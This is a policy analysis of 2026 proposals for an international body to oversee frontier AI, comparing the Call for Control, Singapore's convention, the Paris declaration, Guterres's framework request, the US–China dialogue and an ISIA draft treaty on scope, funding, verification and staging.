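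The treaty would give its director-general a great deal of power. The director-general could stop a company's training run for a month on evidence that later proved wrong, and removing them would take ten of 15 votes. The campaigners accept this because they think failing to stop a single dangerous run could be fatal. Governments that don't share that belief are unlikely to accept the treaty, and the two countries whose developers lead the field would give up the most by joining.

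### What leaders asked for in autumn 2026

**The Call for Control.** Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, launched their *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The text on the Finnish president's website is more cautious. The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution able to "enable verification", which might mean sending inspectors or providing a laboratory that others could use.

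The signatories wanted the institution to convene governments when a model crossed a capability threshold, but they did not name anyone to first test the model and decide that it had crossed. They also left the thresholds to later negotiations, as Hindustan Times pointed out. The leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates were among the first to sign. Britain, France, the United States and China were not on the original list. Guterres welcomed the idea of an institution the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

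**Singapore's convention.** Five days later Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, told the General Assembly that governments should explore "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions, with specific duties added later by governments. Balakrishnan wanted it to cover loss of control over autonomous systems, the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and economic and political disruption. He also thought it was "too late to call for a halt", according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

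He suggested that governments start with scientific cooperation, which they could manage even while they disagreed about rules. They could compare evidence about what AI can do, make their testing methods compatible and report serious incidents to one another quickly. CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* reported that he wanted to build on the UN panel, the dialogue and a commission at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). He also raised the possibility of a new institution with some functions of the ITU, which sets technical standards, and the IAEA. He did not explain how governments would pay for it.

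**The Paris call.** On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about 50 people, many by video. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the resulting declaration. So did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, and four civil society organisations, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also includes Japan, but the Canadian government's list does not. The American Treasury secretary took part, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

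The signatories promised to develop a common method for evaluating advanced models, drawing on the network of national AI institutes. They would pay particular attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository. Developers agreed to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that the signatories would study whether to create a specific mechanism for international cooperation.

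This is the most practical of the political proposals, because it commits companies with frontier models and assigns some work to institutes that already employ evaluators. But the promises are voluntary. The French presidency's announcement had no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the declaration's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up.

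**Guterres's request at Bridgetown.** On 23 November, at a summit the UN held with the government of Barbados, Guterres asked member states for a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year". He wanted it to be "globally inclusive" and "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He did not specify who would provide the oversight, or whether it would cover companies, governments or both. He suggested that countries begin by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (Head Topics, *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*).

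Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, said the framework should help each country develop its own ways of evaluating and managing risk, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The summit's organisers were not seeking a treaty or binding rules. If the framework is that modest, governments could meet Guterres's deadline without creating any new body.

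### A dialogue without a secretariat

After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced two arrangements with China on 25 September, a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In its own statement a day later, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two sides were due to hold another exchange by November.

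The dialogue relies on the two governments' officials and the incident channel between them instead of a secretariat. Each side uses its own analysts and decides what to tell the other. This avoids arguments over a joint budget or foreign inspectors, and the channel could carry a warning within hours. But no independent party keeps a record or checks either side's account, and other countries have no right to hear about an incident that may affect them.

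From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union handled disputes over their arms treaties in a similar way, through a commission where each side had its own staff. The commission worked fairly well because each country could count much of the other's arsenal with its own satellites. Satellites can't show what an unreleased AI model can do, so the United States and China would have to take each other's word for much more.

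### How the proposals compare

In the table, "open" means that the sponsors have not settled the point.

| Proposal | Is the scope defined? | Can it compel information? | Who pays? | Who analyses? | How does the scope change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' Governance Organisation | Broadly: advanced AI | Open | Open | Open; a separate commission would review the science | Open |
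| Trager and colleagues' certification body | Broadly: civilian AI | From countries that want certification | Open | Its auditors and national regulators | New standards |
| UN advisers' possible agency | No | Probably, through verification powers | Open | Open | Open |
| ISIA | Yes: computing, chip clusters and research | Yes, including by challenge inspection | Members, on a scale derived from the UN's | Its secretariat | Director-general for 30 days, then the Council |
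| Call for Control | No: thresholds still to be negotiated | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Singapore's convention | Broadly: three kinds of risk | Open | Open | Open; could build on the UN panel | Probably later agreements |
| Paris call | Broadly: advanced models and some named dangers | No | Open | Independent experts and national institutes | Open |
| Guterres's framework | No | Open | Open | Unnamed independent overseers | Open |
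| US–China dialogue | Partly: AI incidents | No | Each government | Each government | Both governments agree |

Of the proposals for a new body, only the ISIA draft has an answer in every column, and it is also the one governments are least likely to adopt. The leaders who signed the Call for Control agreed on much less. This is normal for a first appeal, since 20 countries would have needed months to negotiate a budget scale. But whether a body can do its work later depends on how governments settle the questions left open. If they agree on the tasks first and leave funding until last, they could create another mandate that must be carried out within existing resources.

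### Can it work without the United States and China?

The most obvious objection to these proposals is that the two countries with the leading developers have not asked for them. The American government told the General Assembly in February that it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies, and in September it preferred a voluntary code for American companies. The Head Topics account calls international regulation of AI "little more than a pipe dream" while the two powers compete.

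Supporters can point out that companies have sometimes gone further than their governments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris call, and their cooperation is more useful to a body that needs to test models than signatures from many countries without a frontier developer. But companies can easily withdraw that cooperation. The American order in June that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models also showed that a company may be unable to keep a promise to cooperate even if it wants to.

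Another reply is that willing countries can begin on their own and make it costly to stay outside. The trade restrictions proposed by Trager and colleagues would do this directly. The EU already does it more simply by requiring companies to follow its rules if they want to sell in its market. A group that included the EU, Japan, Britain and Canada could plausibly persuade American companies to accept common tests, because one set of tests would cost them less than four separate sets. The group would have far less influence over models that a company uses only internally or sells only to its own government.

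### Can anyone verify software?

A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so inspectors can't account for models the way they account for plutonium. Critics conclude that an international verification body would create false confidence. The proposals avoid this problem by checking other things. ISIA's inspectors would mainly monitor chips, which are much harder to hide, and the auditors proposed by Trager and colleagues would examine regulators.

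A body could also check whether developers had done what they promised, which is easier than proving that no dangerous model exists anywhere. Suppose a developer reports the results of 12 safety tests and has falsified three of them. Inspectors choose some of the 12 at random and repeat them. If they repeat two, the chance of catching at least one false result is:

*1 − (9/12 × 8/11) = about 45 per cent*

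If inspectors repeat four tests, the chance of exposing a lie rises to about 75 per cent. A company with a valuable reputation might well be honest at those odds. The calculation assumes that the developer has declared the model, that inspectors can use the same version of it, and that a repeated test would expose the lie. An undeclared model in a military laboratory or a stolen copy would escape this kind of check.

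### Would a new body duplicate the old ones?

International AI governance is already crowded. Homeland Security News Wire's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* describes "a confounding patchwork" of standards, principles, summits and regional laws. The Council of Europe already has a framework convention on AI, which it opened for signature in 2024. That convention deals mainly with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so it overlaps only partly with Singapore's idea. Ministries would still have to follow both.

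Much of what existing bodies do is review research, agree principles and hold meetings, so another body that did the same would add little. Outside the EU, however, nobody has the legal authority to carry out verification. A new body is therefore justified only if governments confine it to work that others can't do. They could also give the new task to an existing organisation, which would save them from setting up offices and a separate administration. All the political proposals lean towards this, though governments can easily use the phrase "existing mechanisms" as an excuse for not paying.

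### Would it try to do too much?

A body that checked frontier models, set technical standards and distributed the benefits of AI would have three quite different kinds of staff. Governments might still need to combine these functions to win enough votes. Balakrishnan wanted every state to have a meaningful stake in any agreement, and the Call for Control also promised countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

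The UN panel published its second thematic brief the day before the Bridgetown summit. The panel found that these countries could benefit from AI by using existing systems, adapting openly available models or building smaller ones for specific tasks, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported. It also found that good local data was especially valuable because people could reuse it, yet attracted the least investment. Helping a country collect farming or health data in its own languages requires different skills from testing whether a model can hack into a power station, so the two jobs probably belong in different organisations.

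The four institutions that Ho and colleagues propose would keep these jobs separate. The ISIA draft keeps the jobs in one organisation but funds them separately, which would at least stop the training programme from using up the inspectors' money. A treaty could also create two bodies at once, which would give countries interested mainly in assistance a reason to vote for inspection.

### Starting small

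Many supporters of a new international AI body accept that governments won't give it strong powers at once, and would have it begin with tasks that need little trust and add others later. For example, a small group of countries could start with a shared incident register and common tests. After two years they could require their own developers to report incidents, and after four they could let the body evaluate unreleased models.

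The 32 states that had signed the Call for Control by late November could afford to start a new body, though recruiting its staff would be harder. Suppose it employed 80 people, made up of the 40 evaluators in the earlier estimate and one colleague for each. If each person cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, and computing cost another $8 million, the total would be $32 million a year, or an average of $1 million per signatory.

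The nuclear agency, the IAEA, gained its powers gradually. Governments founded it in 1957, and If Anyone Builds It notes that the agency was more than ten years old when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new functions. This is a good argument for creating an AI body before governments agree on its final powers, since negotiators can add duties to an organisation that already has trained staff. But it took 40 years and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme for the IAEA to get the Additional Protocol.

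Climate treaties have the same weakness. Governments began negotiating the UN's climate convention after a General Assembly decision in December 1990 and adopted it in May 1992. They agreed on binding emission targets for richer countries in 1997, and those took effect in 2005. An AI convention on the same schedule would impose its first serious duties in about 2041.

A staged plan would therefore need to include the later stages from the start. The founding text could give the body the right to test unreleased models from a fixed date, unless a majority votes to delay it. Opponents would then need a majority to stop the next stage, whereas supporters normally need one to start it. Fewer governments would probably sign such a text, but those that did would have committed to more than exploring an idea.

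### What is scheduled next

The General Assembly is due to meet on 15 December 2026 and to take up the Russian draft resolution on the UN panel and dialogue at some point that month. The resolution could affect both bodies before governments agree on any new one. If the Assembly opened formal talks on a convention in December and negotiated as fast as it did on climate, it would finish in about May 2028, six months after Guterres's deadline. A non-binding framework could be quicker, since governments took about 11 months to turn their promise of an AI panel into a four-page resolution.

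Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants AI to be prominent on the agenda and has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Libnanews. The G20 has no permanent secretariat and can't create binding law, but the United States and China are both members.

In May 2027 the UN dialogue meets in New York, where its co-chairs are supposed to help governments find "common understandings". The meeting would be a natural place to discuss who might pay for and staff a new institution, although the dialogue can't create one.

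By then the UN will have a new Secretary-General. Head Topics reported in late November that governments had yet to select one, so there was no programme on AI to judge. Guterres said he would advise his successor to make controlling AI a priority. The successor could assign more of the UN's existing analysts to AI without a treaty, but would need the General Assembly's approval to pay for new ones.
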